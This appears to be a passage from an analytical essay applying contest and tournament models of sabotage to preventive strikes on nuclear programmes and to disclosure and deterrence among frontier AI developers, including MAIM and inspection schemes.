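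The two effects could cancel out, so the 2013 paper examined risk-taking separately. It found that the result of the first game barely affected how much risk teams took. One explanation is that taking risks in football also helps the opponent, because a team that pushes everyone forward leaves its own goal open.

The later version, *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* (Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach, 2017), also tests for sabotage and again finds none of the effects it looks for. This is a reason not to assume that professionals behave as the models predict. But it is little evidence on whether laggards strike at leaders, because the sabotage tested for is a leader's attempt to protect its lead. A footballer's foul can also do much less damage than a strike in the points race.

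### Whether a loser has nothing to lose

A laggard has little left to lose when the punishment is losing its place in the race. Suppose a strike at (1,4) requires no resources and always works, but the organiser may find out and disqualify the saboteur. The laggard wins 6.25% of the time without the strike and 18.75% of the time if it strikes and isn't caught, so it gains as long as the risk of disqualification is below two-thirds. At (1,2), the limit is one half, so disqualification is a weaker deterrent for the laggard who is further behind.

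A prize for the loser reverses this. Suppose the winner receives 100, the loser 40, and a disqualified player nothing. At (1,4), the laggard expects 43.75 if it does not strike and 51.25 if it strikes and is not disqualified. A 15% risk of disqualification is enough to deter it, compared with about 21% at (1,2). The distant laggard is easier to deter because most of its expected payoff is the loser's prize.

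A second prize also narrows the gap between winning and losing, which makes a strike less valuable. In the example with a fixed cost of 14, raising the loser's prize from 0 to 40 reduces V from 100 to 60. A laggard with two steps left would then strike only when the leader has one left, for a gain of 15, and a laggard with four steps left would never strike. Giving prizes to more people also seems to discourage risk-taking. In the experiment in *Risk-taking in tournaments* (Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann, 2016), people took more risk when a smaller proportion of contestants could win.

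Whether reprisals deter a laggard depends on what the victim can attack. If the leader at (1,4) responds to a strike by pushing the laggard back one step, the reprisal lowers the laggard's chance of winning by 7.8 percentage points, to 10.9%. That is still higher than the 6.25% it would have had without striking. The same reprisal reduces the chance of a laggard at (1,2) by almost 19 points, because that laggard is closer to winning. But a victim can also retaliate outside the race, where even a laggard with no hope of the prize may have a great deal to lose.

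In additional sessions of the Bonn experiment, Harbring and colleagues told each player who had sabotaged them. Players were then more likely to attack somebody who had attacked them in the previous round. Underdogs sabotaged a lone favourite 55.67% of the time, down from 73.67% when attackers could stay anonymous. However, identifying attackers did not reduce sabotage in groups of three equal players. *Dissent, sabotage, and leader behaviour in contests* reports that official sanctions deterred every type of misconduct it examined in European football.

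A strike can also endanger the saboteur directly. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention armies that burn land and crops as they retreat, to leave nothing for the enemy. An army that has given up the land for good loses little, but one that hopes to return destroys its own future supplies. Suppose each strike in the points race has a 5% chance of causing an accident that costs both players 100. This raises the expected cost of a strike from 14 to 19, so of the laggards in the first table, only the one at (1,2) would still attack.

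The laggard holds back only partly, because it counts its own share of the danger and ignores the equal loss to the leader. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta found that teams that committed more sabotage reduced attendance at their rivals' stadiums, a small example of harm that falls on others.

A danger that comes from the end of the race itself has the opposite effect. A laggard that expects to suffer when somebody finishes may strike just to delay the finish, and this motive grows stronger as it falls further behind. Pushing the leader back one step lengthens the race by an average of one round at (1,2) but 1.6 rounds at (1,4), where the laggard is less likely to finish first and cut the delay short. At (1,4), the better chance of winning is worth 12.5 to the laggard, and if each extra round is worth 5, the delay adds about 8. The total exceeds the strike's cost of 14, so a laggard that would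 have given up if only the prize mattered attacks instead.

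## When to strike if the finish is known

A laggard that must strike now or never only has to decide whether a strike is worthwhile today, but many saboteurs can choose when to strike. If the laggard in the points race can keep one strike in reserve, and both players know where the finish is, it does best to wait at least until the leader has one step left.

### A strike held in reserve

Suppose a strike costs the laggard c and pushes the leader back one step, no matter when the laggard uses it. The leader has at least two steps left, and the laggard is deciding whether to strike now or wait one round. If the leader wins that round, the laggard can still strike, which puts both players where an earlier strike would have put them. The same is true if the laggard wins the round but has not yet finished. The laggard therefore loses nothing by waiting, and saves c if it goes on to win without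 striking.

At position (3,2), luck has put the laggard in front. If the laggard strikes at once, the race moves to (4,2), and its probability of winning is ½ × 0.6875 + ½ × 0.9375 = 0.8125. The table shows what happens if the laggard waits for the leader's last step instead.

| What happens first | Probability | Position after the strike | Laggard's chance from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laggard finishes | 1/2 | No strike needed | 1 |
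| The leader reaches its last step, laggard needs 2 | 1/4 | (2,2) | 0.5 |
| The leader reaches its last step, laggard needs 1 | 1/4 | (2,1) | 0.75 |

The overall chance is again 0.8125, but the laggard pays for the strike only half the time, so its expected cost is c/2.

With a prize of 100 and a strike that costs 14, the laggard at (3,2) can expect 68.75 if it never strikes, 67.25 if it strikes at once and 74.25 if it waits. Striking at once is the worst choice, but being able to strike later adds 5.5 to what the laggard could expect if it never struck. Economists call this benefit of keeping a choice open its option value.

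### The cut-off at the last step

Waiting becomes dangerous when the leader has one step left, because the next round may end the race. Suppose the laggard still needs b steps, where b is at least 2. If it holds back and then wins the round, it has lost nothing, since it can strike then. If it holds back and the leader wins the round, the race is over. A laggard that had already struck would still be in the race at (1,b), with a chance of 1/2^b, because it would have to win b rounds in a row. The strike is therefore worth making only if

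c < V / 2^b

For a laggard that also has one step left, the cut-off is V/4, because winning the next round would give it the prize and make the strike unnecessary.

The next table compares these cut-offs with the now-or-never gains from the previous section. For a prize of 100, each figure is the highest cost at which a laggard would strike at the leader's last step.

| Laggard's steps left | Strike now or never | Strike can be held |
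|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 1.6 |

When a strike costs 14, a laggard three steps from the finish would use it if this were its only opportunity. If it can save the strike for later, it waits, despite an even chance of losing in the next round, because it would rather strike from two steps away. Last-moment sabotage therefore comes from close rivals, or from distant ones if the cost is low.

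### What breaks the rule

The argument for waiting assumes that a late strike does as much damage as an early one. Suppose instead that a strike always works while the leader has two or more steps left but works only with probability r at the last step, perhaps because the leader has made backup copies of its work. At (2,2), striking at once is better than waiting if

1 − r > (4/3) × (c/V)

With a prize of 100 and a cost of 14, striking early is better if a last-step strike would work less than about 81% of the time. Even a small loss of effectiveness makes waiting the worse choice, because waiting from this position saves only a quarter of the cost on average. If late strikes do more damage than early ones, the case for waiting is stronger.

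The laggard must also be able to act quickly. If a strike takes one round to prepare and the laggard orders it at the leader's last step, half the time the leader finishes before the strike. To be sure of striking in time, a laggard that needs m rounds to prepare must order the strike when the leader has m + 1 steps left. Seeing the leader's progress one round late has the same effect as needing one more round to prepare.

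Allowing repeated strikes changes who attacks more than when they attack. Suppose the laggard can strike before every round, at a cost of 14 each time. At (1,4), a laggard with only one strike saves it and can expect just 9. With unlimited strikes, it pushes the leader back whenever the leader reaches its last step, and is certain to win eventually. This takes five strikes on average, which cost 70 and leave the laggard with 30. A laggard too far behind to use a single strike may therefore be willing to pay for repeated ones, if the leader cannot prevent the later strikes or retaliate.

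Effort can also change the best moment to strike. In Vickers's race, a laggard that delays its strike is in a more discouraging position while it waits, and the gain from a setback can shrink as the leader advances. These effects do not settle the best timing, because a leader who knew that the laggard could still strike would also adjust its effort.

### Preventive war

Political scientists study a similar choice called preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival before the rival becomes stronger. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) model two states that bargain in every period over how to divide something they both want. State A has a new weapon and state B is trying to get it. Either can go to war, and the winner takes everything from then on. Once B has the weapon, A's chance of winning a war falls from p to q, so B can demand a larger share. B would like to promise not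 to use its new strength, but A has no reason to believe that promise.

If the whole stake is worth 1 per period, A attacks when

p − c_A + (δ / (1 − δ)) × λ × (p − q − c_A − c_B) > 1

Here c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs of war per period, δ is their patience, and λ is the chance that B gets the weapon in the next period. The 1 on the right is the most B can concede to keep the peace for now. Suppose A's chance of winning would fall from 90% to 50% if B got the weapon, war costs each side 0.05 per period, and δ is 0.9. A then attacks if λ is above 5.6%. If war costs each side 0.1, the threshold rises to 11%. If the fall is smaller than the two sides' combined costs of war, A never attacks.

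Weapons programmes usually become more likely to succeed as they advance. A therefore puts off war while λ is low and attacks when λ crosses the threshold. This is close to the last-step rule, except that A does not know exactly where the finish is and may act too late. Bas and Coe call B "lucky" if it succeeds while A still thinks there is time to act.

Bas and Coe apply this to the Soviet Union's first atomic test in 1949. In the preceding years, American intelligence agreed that a test would most likely come by 1953, with a low chance of one in 1951 or 1952. Historians usually say the United States did not attack because of the military burden or moral objections. Bas and Coe reply that the United States built up its forces in two years once it decided to, and that it had no reason to prepare earlier if it expected several more years of nuclear monopoly. They acknowledge that their model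 cannot show which explanation is right.

The United States already had the bomb in this case, so it was not a laggard. Its success did not end the contest, because a second state could still gain a great deal by building its own. A state that has already finished cannot avoid a strike by finishing first, as the laggard in the points race can, but it can avoid one if the rival's programme stalls, the rival gives up, or the two reach a deal.

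Bas and Coe also consider the period before either state has the weapon, which is closer to an ordinary race. A state that expects its rival to get the weapon first may fight early, especially if it thinks whoever does will then attack the other. Their example is the Six-Day War of 1967, when Egypt and Israel both had nuclear programmes. On one reading of the evidence, Israel attacked partly because it feared an Egyptian strike on its reactor at Dimona. Other historians dispute this, and Bas and Coe use the case only as an illustration.

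### Judging how close a rival is

In the 2012 model, the attacker knows the odds of success in each period. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) adds uncertainty about how far the rival has got. The rival's programme has two stages. In each period, the rival completes the first stage with probability ε or, if it has already done so, the second with probability λ. The attacker sometimes learns which stage the programme has reached. In the case relevant here, it attacks immediately if it finds the rival in the second stage. It may also attack after k periods without news, because its suspicion has grown.

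If ε is 0.3 and λ is 0.1, the model's equations imply that the observer puts the chance that the rival is already in the second stage at 28% after one silent period, 60% after three and 77% after five. Silence is weaker evidence that the rival has reached the second stage if that stage is easier than the first, since a rival that had reached it would probably have finished. With ε at 0.2 and λ at 0.5, the estimate never rises above 25%.

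An attack based on suspicion may hit a programme that is still in its first stage. Bas and Coe call this a "mistaken" war, even though the rival was trying to build the weapon. Better monitoring makes such wars less likely and generally lets the observer wait longer. A faster second stage usually has the opposite effect, and the observer often attacks so much sooner that the rival is less likely to get the weapon than if its programme had been slower.

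Waiting can also leave time for a deal. In later work, Bas and Coe find that deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous because the rival is giving up more, but it is backed by the threat of immediate conflict instead of sanctions. A state that expects a generous offer later may therefore refuse an early one and continue its programme.

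### Attacks considered and attacks carried out

The evidence on timing depends on whether one counts attacks that states considered or attacks they carried out. Bas and Coe compared Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps's data on both with intelligence estimates. They treated a programme as near success if the earliest date in the estimate's most likely range was no more than four years away. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, the chance of an attack in peacetime was about 6% when a programme seemed near success and 1.9% when it did not. Serious consideration of an attack was more than 14 times as likely when a programme seemed near success.

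The difference in actual attacks is much less certain because there have been so few. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, written in January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Bas and Coe classify both programmes as still in their first stage, so neither strike came at the last step.

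Several states considered attacking when a rival was close to success, but held back. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes how the Kennedy administration discussed bombing China's nuclear plants or sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them. The United States did neither, and China tested a bomb in 1964. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union detected apparent preparations for a South African nuclear test and asked the United States to help it attack, but the United States did not agree. In the 1980s, India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute.

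One explanation is that strikes become less effective as programmes advance. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. The attacks that worked came well before the threat was imminent. Wartime attacks did worse, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were.

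Kreps and Fuhrmann point out that early attacks are the hardest to justify under international law and so the most likely to bring condemnation. A state that waits gains a better justification but may lose the chance to do much damage. The last-step rule holds only if the better justification and the money saved by waiting outweigh that loss. The two peacetime strikes suggest that they did not outweigh it for Israel.

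Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, find little sign in their data that the prospect of retaliation or condemnation deters attacks on nuclear programs. States attack when they believe that a rival might use the bomb or behave aggressively once it has one. But Fuhrmann's survey attributes American restraint towards China and North Korea partly to the military consequences of attacking, and India's restraint towards Pakistan partly to the fear of condemnation. Fear of reprisals may deter attacks in particular cases even if it does not explain the overall pattern.

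Almost all of this evidence concerns attackers that were not behind. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but it almost certainly had them by 1981. The clearest example of a laggard planning an attack is Egypt's 1967 plan to destroy Dimona, which it never carried out. The Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway from 1942 to 1944 took place in a real race, since both sides were working on a bomb. A bombing raid in November 1943 set back the plant's production by a few months.

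### Osirak and al Kibar

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq for peaceful purposes and that international inspectors monitored. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced "three, four, five bombs", and he spoke of a threat to Israel's existence. But Iraq was not about to have a weapon. Bas and Coe note that it had not finished building a suitable reactor.

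Israel had practical reasons not to wait. Once a reactor is running, it contains highly radioactive material, and bombing it could contaminate the surrounding area. Starting the reactor would therefore have been a milestone that made an attack riskier, even though Iraq would still have been years from a bomb. Iraq's programme also depended on one main site, so a single raid could do great damage.

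The length of the delay Israel gained is still in dispute. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid, and Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. But the programme had continued at sites the United States did not know about, some of which escaped the bombing that year. Bas and Coe assume, as most experts do, that Iraq would have succeeded without the war. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center warns that attacks can drive a programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security. The ten years without an Iraqi bomb therefore do not measure the effect of the raid, because nobody knows how much Iraq could have achieved with a monitored reactor or how much harder it worked because of the attack.

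Israel's strike on Syria in September 2007 was similarly timed. Israel bombed a reactor at al Kibar, which Syria was building with North Korean help, before it began operating. Syria was not close to a bomb either. Israel and the United States both had the means to attack but disagreed about whether it was worthwhile. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had asked President George W. Bush to destroy the reactor. According to Fuhrmann, Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused because an unannounced attack on a sovereign country would cause "severe blowback".

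Syria bulldozed the remains and did not rebuild the reactor. This delay has lasted much longer than most, but the project might have failed even without the raid. It had relied on foreign help and a single site, and civil war broke out in Syria in 2011.

### Iran and the zone of immunity

Iran had several sites and more expertise of its own, which made a late strike less promising. Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, used "zone of immunity" for the point beyond which a limited attack would no longer cause a significant delay. In a late 2011 interview reported in The Forward's *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb*, he said Iran was spreading its programme over more sites with more hidden parts. He expected that in about nine months "no one can do anything practically about it".

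In the points race, this is a forecast that r, the chance that a last-step strike works, will soon fall below the cut-off. A state that believes the forecast has to attack before the zone begins, even if its rival is still far from a weapon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Would We Know if Iran Decides Build Bomb* raises the objection that, if the deadline depends on how well Iran can protect its plants, an attack would hit a capability that Iran might never have decided to turn into a weapon.

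The zone also begins at different times for different attackers. In *Will Israel Attack Iran*, a magazine article from early 2012, Barak said that once Iran was inside the zone, surgical strikes by Israel, Europe or the United States would all fail to cause a significant delay. But that August, an Israeli "decision-maker", whom Rosenthal (2012) identifies as Barak in *Barak and Barack*, told an interviewer that Iran was not yet approaching the zone for the Americans, because they had larger bombs and could attack repeatedly. On that assessment, Israel could let its own window close only if it trusted the United States to act later.

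The deadline also moved. The Jewish Press (2012) noted that by November 2012 Barak had put off the critical point from about that time to the following spring or early summer. Israel may have improved its estimate, but a state that wants its ally to act also has a reason to say that time is running out. *Restraining an Ally* (2018) describes how Israel's repeated signals deeply worried officials in Washington, who feared a regional war. Barak later described three occasions between 2010 and 2012 when plans to strike fell through (Los Angeles Times, *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned*, 2015).

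In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. They also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran's facilities were dispersed, some were probably secret, and its experts could rebuild what an attacker destroyed. Israel and Iran exchanged direct strikes in 2024, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites.

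Officials gave different accounts of how close Iran was by then. In March 2025, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. When the attack began in June, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could produce one within a year, or even within a few months. Both statements could be true, because a country can be able to build a weapon quickly without actually building one. Iran already had uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, so in material terms it was much nearer to a bomb than Iraq was in 1981 or Syria in 2007.

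The strikes of June 2025 did not end Iran's nuclear programme, and the United States and Israel began a longer campaign in early 2026. Jakes (2026), in *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran’s Nuclear Program. Here’s Where That Stands*, reported in August that the fighting might have slowed the programme but had not stopped it. In February, international inspectors had estimated Iran's stock of 60% uranium at about 970 pounds (440 kilograms), enough for nine or ten bombs after a few weeks of processing. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) described the key sites as badly damaged, and a longer Hebrew version quoted experts who believed Iran could still make a bomb in less than a year.

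That is roughly what Netanyahu had said 14 months earlier. Iran had not built a bomb in the meantime, but the estimates do not show that it was further from one. The damage may still slow it down in ways the estimates don't measure. According to the Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites*, retrieving the 60% uranium would probably take weeks or months and require special machinery and protective suits. If Iran had never decided to build a weapon, the 14 months cannot count as a delay.

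The attacks also made it harder to judge when another would be necessary. In June 2026, the Associated Press's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had no information about the stockpile. Murphy's *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution* (2026) reported that Iran had not told the agency what had happened to the bombed sites or the material in them. In Bas and Coe's model, an observer in this position grows more suspicious with each period of silence and may attack without new evidence. By September, a new report had raised alarm about an underground site at Pickaxe Mountain. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) noted that President Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike it.

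## Disclosing progress and becoming a target

Iran's silence about its bombed sites may protect what is left of its nuclear programme, or it may provoke another attack. Any leader in a race with sabotage faces a similar dilemma. Showing progress can discourage rivals and attract money and staff, but it also helps saboteurs choose a target. A leader that hides its progress loses those benefits, and rivals may assume it is further ahead than it is.

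### What a hidden lead is worth

In Gürtler and Münster's three-player game, with a prize of 36 and a sabotage cost of 1, a player's expected payoff from the last round is 0 if it alone has visibly advanced and 11 if no player has advanced. Hiding the ranking makes early work worthwhile.

Suppose player A advances in secret while B and C stand still. B and C think all three are level, so each tosses a coin to choose a target. A attacks B. Everyone also takes a step in the last round, which cancels out. The table shows the four equally likely results, with positions measured from where B and C stood.

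| What B and C do | A ends at | B ends at | C ends at | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attack A | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B attacks A, C attacks B | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B attacks C, C attacks A | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| They attack each other | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

On average, A wins with probability 0.625, which is worth 22.5, or 21.5 after subtracting 1 for the attack. Without the attack, A would win half the time and expect 18. The coin tosses are not essential either, because A wins for certain and gets 35 if the three attack in a circle.

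A free step that is worth −11 in public is therefore worth 10.5 in secret. This ends the equilibrium in which nobody advances, because each player would gain by secretly advancing while the others stood still. Once everybody advances, nobody has a lead, but no player would gain by standing still again, because one who did so while the others moved could expect only 3.5.

Secrecy also hides early sabotage. Suppose all three players advance in the first round and plan to attack only in the last. A player who secretly attacks one rival early and the other late wins half the time and can expect 16 after paying for both attacks, so this plan is not an equilibrium either. If nobody sees any positions until the end, there is an equilibrium in which every player works in both rounds and attacks each rival once. The players take six steps instead of three, their attacks undo all six, and each player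 can expect 10.

The experiment by Gürtler and colleagues indicates that concealing interim results makes people work harder, which supports the first half of this argument, about effort. An organiser who cares about the output left after sabotage would also need to know whether concealment increases sabotage.

Telling people how they rank can motivate them even when their pay does not depend on it. In a laboratory experiment by Charness and colleagues, everyone received the same fixed pay, and those who learned their rank performed better than those who did not. When subjects could also pay to damage each other's results, final performance was significantly worse than with feedback alone. Sabotage reduced performance directly, and people who expected it made less effort.

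### Able players who hold back

A player can also hide its strength by working less. Ishida's *Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments* (2012) models two workers who compete for a prize in each of two periods. Each worker is either able or less able and knows only their own type. In each period, a worker either works, sabotages or does nothing. Each worker sees how productive the other has been, while the employer sees only a noisy measure of output.

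Suppose an able worker produces 7 when working and 3 when idle, a less able one produces 3 and 1, and sabotage cancels the victim's work. If both work, the able worker leads by 4. If the less able worker sabotages instead of working, their own output falls to 1 but the able worker's falls to 3, so the lead narrows to 2. Against another less able worker, sabotage and work both leave the two level, and sabotage costs more. So a worker has reason to sabotage only a rival who is known, or strongly suspected, to be able.

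An able worker who works in the first period produces 7, which reveals their ability, while one who does nothing produces 3, the same as a less able worker who works hard. Ishida compares this to the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back because good results today lead the employer to demand more tomorrow, but here they hold back because a colleague might sabotage them. If sabotage is neither too hard nor too easy, no contract can make both workers work in both periods. The idle first round requires at least three players in Gürtler and Münster's game, but two are enough here because early output reveals an ability that will still matter later.

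Ishida offers two ways to prevent the sabotage, though each may lead some workers to stop trying. A "fast-track" scheme puts most of the reward in the first period, which leaves less to gain from sabotage in the second. Able workers then work in both periods, but less able ones may give up in the second. A "late-selection" scheme puts most of the reward in the second period. Less able workers then work in both periods, but able ones may idle through the first to avoid getting too far ahead. The fast track suits jobs where ability and effort strongly reinforce each other, while late selection suits jobs that need workers to produce similar amounts.

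The fast track resembles a technology race in which firms earn a lot from intermediate products, and late selection resembles one in which nearly all the profit goes to whoever finishes first. By Ishida's reasoning, a strong developer has more reason to look ordinary in the second kind of race. The analogy is loose because nobody sets the prizes in a technology race the way an employer can.

In another model, published in 2013, Gürtler and Münster assume that players suffer psychologically from being sabotaged. They find that some players may help their rivals early on, or even damage their own work, to avoid becoming targets.

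### When it pays to look strong

Without sabotage, a strong player often gains by showing its strength. For example, suppose two players compete for a prize of 100, and each player's chance of winning is its share of total effort. A unit of effort costs the laggard 1. It costs the leader either 0.25 or 0.5, with equal probability, and the laggard does not know which. In equilibrium, the laggard makes 19.3 units of effort. If the leader proves that its cost is 0.25, the laggard cuts its effort to 16, and the leader's expected payoff rises from 60.9 to 64.

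If publishing the proof raises the expected damage from sabotage by more than that gain of 3.1, this leader should not publish, unless the publicity brings other benefits such as investment.

Showing progress may also make rivals try harder. *Procuring New Ideas* (Bossard, Möller and Roux, 2026) studies an innovation tournament without sabotage. Each of two players pays for an idea of random quality, then decides whether to pay for another. The player with the single best idea wins. Before the second decision, the players learn either nothing about each other's first idea, only whose is better, or exactly how good the other's is.

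Learning who is ahead makes the follower keener to try again and the leader less keen. Learning exactly how good the leader's idea is discourages the follower if that idea is hard to beat and encourages the follower otherwise. Overall, information reduces investment when the prize is large relative to the cost of a second idea, which is probably the case in a race to build advanced AI. If the prize is 100 and a second idea costs 10, the model's equations imply that the two players together buy 1.30 further ideas on average when they know nothing and 1.12 when they know everything. If a second idea costs 40, they buy 0.35 when they know nothing and 0.37 when they know everything.

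In their laboratory experiment, participants with full information invested more than the model predicted. Followers invested more when the leader's idea was only slightly better than theirs, and leaders responded by investing more themselves. This is odd because a new idea's quality did not depend on the old one, so being close gave the follower no special advantage. Bossard and colleagues also cite Lemus and Marshall's estimate that the data-science platform Kaggle would receive 21% fewer submissions without its public leaderboard. A leader that publishes a narrow lead may therefore provoke more competition as well as more sabotage.

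### Silence as a signal

Rivals may draw conclusions from a leader's silence, so a leader cannot always hide its costs by disclosing nothing. In the example with a prize of 100, the leader whose effort costs 0.25 gains by proving it. Once such leaders do so, the laggard can infer that a leader offering no proof is the weaker kind, and it raises its effort from 19.3 to 22.2. The weaker leader's expected payoff falls from 47.6 to 44.4, so it would have preferred that no leader could prove its costs.

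Ewerhart and Lareida (2024), in *Voluntary Disclosure in Asymmetric Contests*, show that full disclosure occurs in a wide range of contests where luck plays a part. They assume that each player can prove its strength and that one player is clearly the favourite, whatever private information the two hold. Full disclosure is then the only equilibrium outcome. The strongest type of favourite reveals its strength to discourage the underdog, and the weakest type of underdog reveals its weakness in the hope that the favourite will try less hard. Once these types disclose, the next strongest favourite and the next weakest underdog have the same reasons to do so, and so on. If only one player has private information, the result holds even without a clear favourite.

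In an earlier version of the paper, Ewerhart and Grünseis point out that full disclosure can leave every player worse off than if they had all agreed beforehand to say nothing. They also note that their main conclusion is the opposite of the corresponding finding for contests without luck, where the highest effort always wins.

The players in Ewerhart and Lareida's model cannot sabotage each other, and adding sabotage can change who wants to disclose their progress first. Suppose B and C in the three-player game wrongly believe that A is a step ahead, and both attack it. A ends up two steps behind where it would have been and is certain to lose, even though it was only level with B and C. A level player therefore has a strong reason to prove that it is level. If level players can prove this, the one that stays silent must be the leader, and secrecy no longer protects it.

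However, this kind of proof is hard to give, because a developer can demonstrate a capability but can hardly demonstrate that it has nothing better in reserve. Ewerhart and Lareida find that disclosure can break down when the information is unverifiable, when the players can commit themselves in advance, or when their likely strengths are too similar. In their model, rivals ignore mere claims, even when a trustworthy third party passes them on.

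Competitors can also learn from an organiser's silence. Gürtler and Harbring study an employer who knows the interim results of a tournament but cannot commit in advance to when it will announce them. In equilibrium, the employer reveals the results if the workers are fairly close, so workers who hear nothing can infer a wide gap. Laboratory experiments gave the model some support. A regulator free to choose when to publish standings could expose a leader in the same way by publishing less often.

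### Hiding the number of competitors

An organiser can also conceal how many players are competing. Stäbler (2025), in *Disclosure policy in contests with sabotage and group size uncertainty*, finds that concealment can raise total performance without changing the average amount of effort or sabotage. In the model, each potential contestant enters with a fixed probability. Players know who their potential rivals are but not which of them have entered, so they can sabotage all of them whether or not the organiser discloses the number of contestants.

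The gain comes mostly from the case where only one player has entered. If that player knew it was alone, it would make no effort because it would win anyway. Because it doesn't know, it keeps working in case it has rivals, and there is no one to sabotage its work.

Stäbler tested this with groups of three or five potential contestants, who each had a 25% or 75% chance of entering. The chance that an entrant was alone ranged from 0.4% to 56% across the four treatments. The experimenter donated more to charity when the group performed better, which made effort socially valuable and sabotage socially harmful. Concealment raised performance in the three treatments where the chance of being alone was at least 6%, and made no difference where it was 0.4%. Average effort and sabotage were about the same under both policies, except that concealment slightly increased sabotage in groups of three with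 a 25% chance of entry.

This helps an organiser who wants more output, but a leader with real rivals still suffers about as much sabotage as before. Players who knew they were in groups of three to five also sabotaged more than the theory predicts, so a larger field offered less protection than expected.

### What AI developers reveal

A product launch is the most convincing disclosure an AI developer can make, because customers and rivals can test the model themselves. But it establishes only a minimum for the developer's progress, since developers usually have newer models in testing than the ones they sell.

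Benchmark scores vary more in value. Anyone with access to a released model can repeat the test and check the score. If nobody outside the company can use the model, then on Ewerhart and Lareida's reasoning, rivals should ignore the score unless an outsider has verified it. Missing scores are ambiguous. If a developer leaves out a well-known test, customers may assume that its model did badly, while a rival government may suspect that the developer is hiding how well it did.

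Through required reports, a government can learn something about unreleased models without revealing to everyone who is ahead. As passed in 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to send a state office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The act exempts these summaries from public-records requests. But each recipient adds another way for the information to leak, and a foreign rival may not believe a report it cannot read.

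The gap between internal and public models matters most to a saboteur waiting for the right moment. Suppose both players in the points race appear to need two more steps, the prize is 100, and the laggard has one strike that costs 14. If the laggard is sure of the leader's position, it waits. Now suppose the laggard suspects that the leader has secretly taken one more step, and the next round will reveal whether it has.

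| What the laggard can expect | Leader has hidden nothing | Leader has hidden one step |
|---|---|---|
| Strike at once | 54.75 | 36 |
| Wait one round | 58.25 | 30.5 |

The laggard strikes at once if it thinks the chance of a hidden step is above about 39%. A leader that has hidden a step gains if nobody suspects it, because its chance of winning is then 62.5%, compared with 50% if the laggard knows and strikes. Suspicion above the 39% threshold removes that gain and also exposes a leader that has hidden nothing to an immediate strike. That leader's chance of winning is the same as if the laggard had waited, but one time in four a laggard that waited would have finished without striking.

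A developer gains little by hiding its lead if everyone assumes it has one. The more routinely developers withhold their best models, the less rivals can learn from a launch about who is ahead, and the more they must rely on suspicion.

### Secrecy and deterrence

A threat of sabotage can deter a rival only if the rival's behaviour affects whether the sabotage happens. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is the proposal that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage projects that attempt it. It can therefore work only if states can see each other's progress. A leader that hides its progress to protect itself makes it harder for others to tell whether it is holding back or secretly trying to win.

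Suppose a state would gain B by pushing past some agreed limit and would lose H if a rival sabotaged its project. The rival strikes with probability d if the state passes the limit, and with probability f by mistake if the state stays below it. Restraint is the better choice if

(d − f) × H > B

If B is 30 and H is 60, the state holds back only if d exceeds f by more than 50 percentage points. With good information, d might be 80% and f 10%. The state's expected payoff is then −18 from passing the limit and −6 from restraint, so it holds back. If secrecy lowers d to 60% and raises f to 20%, the expected payoff from passing the limit rises to −6 and the payoff from restraint falls to −12, so the state goes ahead.

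One answer is to disclose progress to a trusted inspector, who announces only whether anyone has passed the limit. This could keep d high and f low without publishing a ranking. The inspector would have to examine the projects rather than relay what developers say about themselves, since relayed claims would be cheap talk, which the players in Ewerhart and Lareida's model ignore. A fixed timetable would also help, because nobody could then read meaning into a late report, as workers can in Gürtler and Harbring's model. The developers would also have to commit to the arrangement in advance. Otherwise, those with something to gain from proving their position would do so anyway, and the silence of the rest would again be informative.

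Even good inspection may not prevent an attack. Israel bombed Osirak although international inspectors were monitoring it. An inspector can report where a project stands today, but a state that fears the project's next stage may prefer to strike early. Spies would also want the inspectors' records, because they would contain the ranking that the arrangement is meant to hide.

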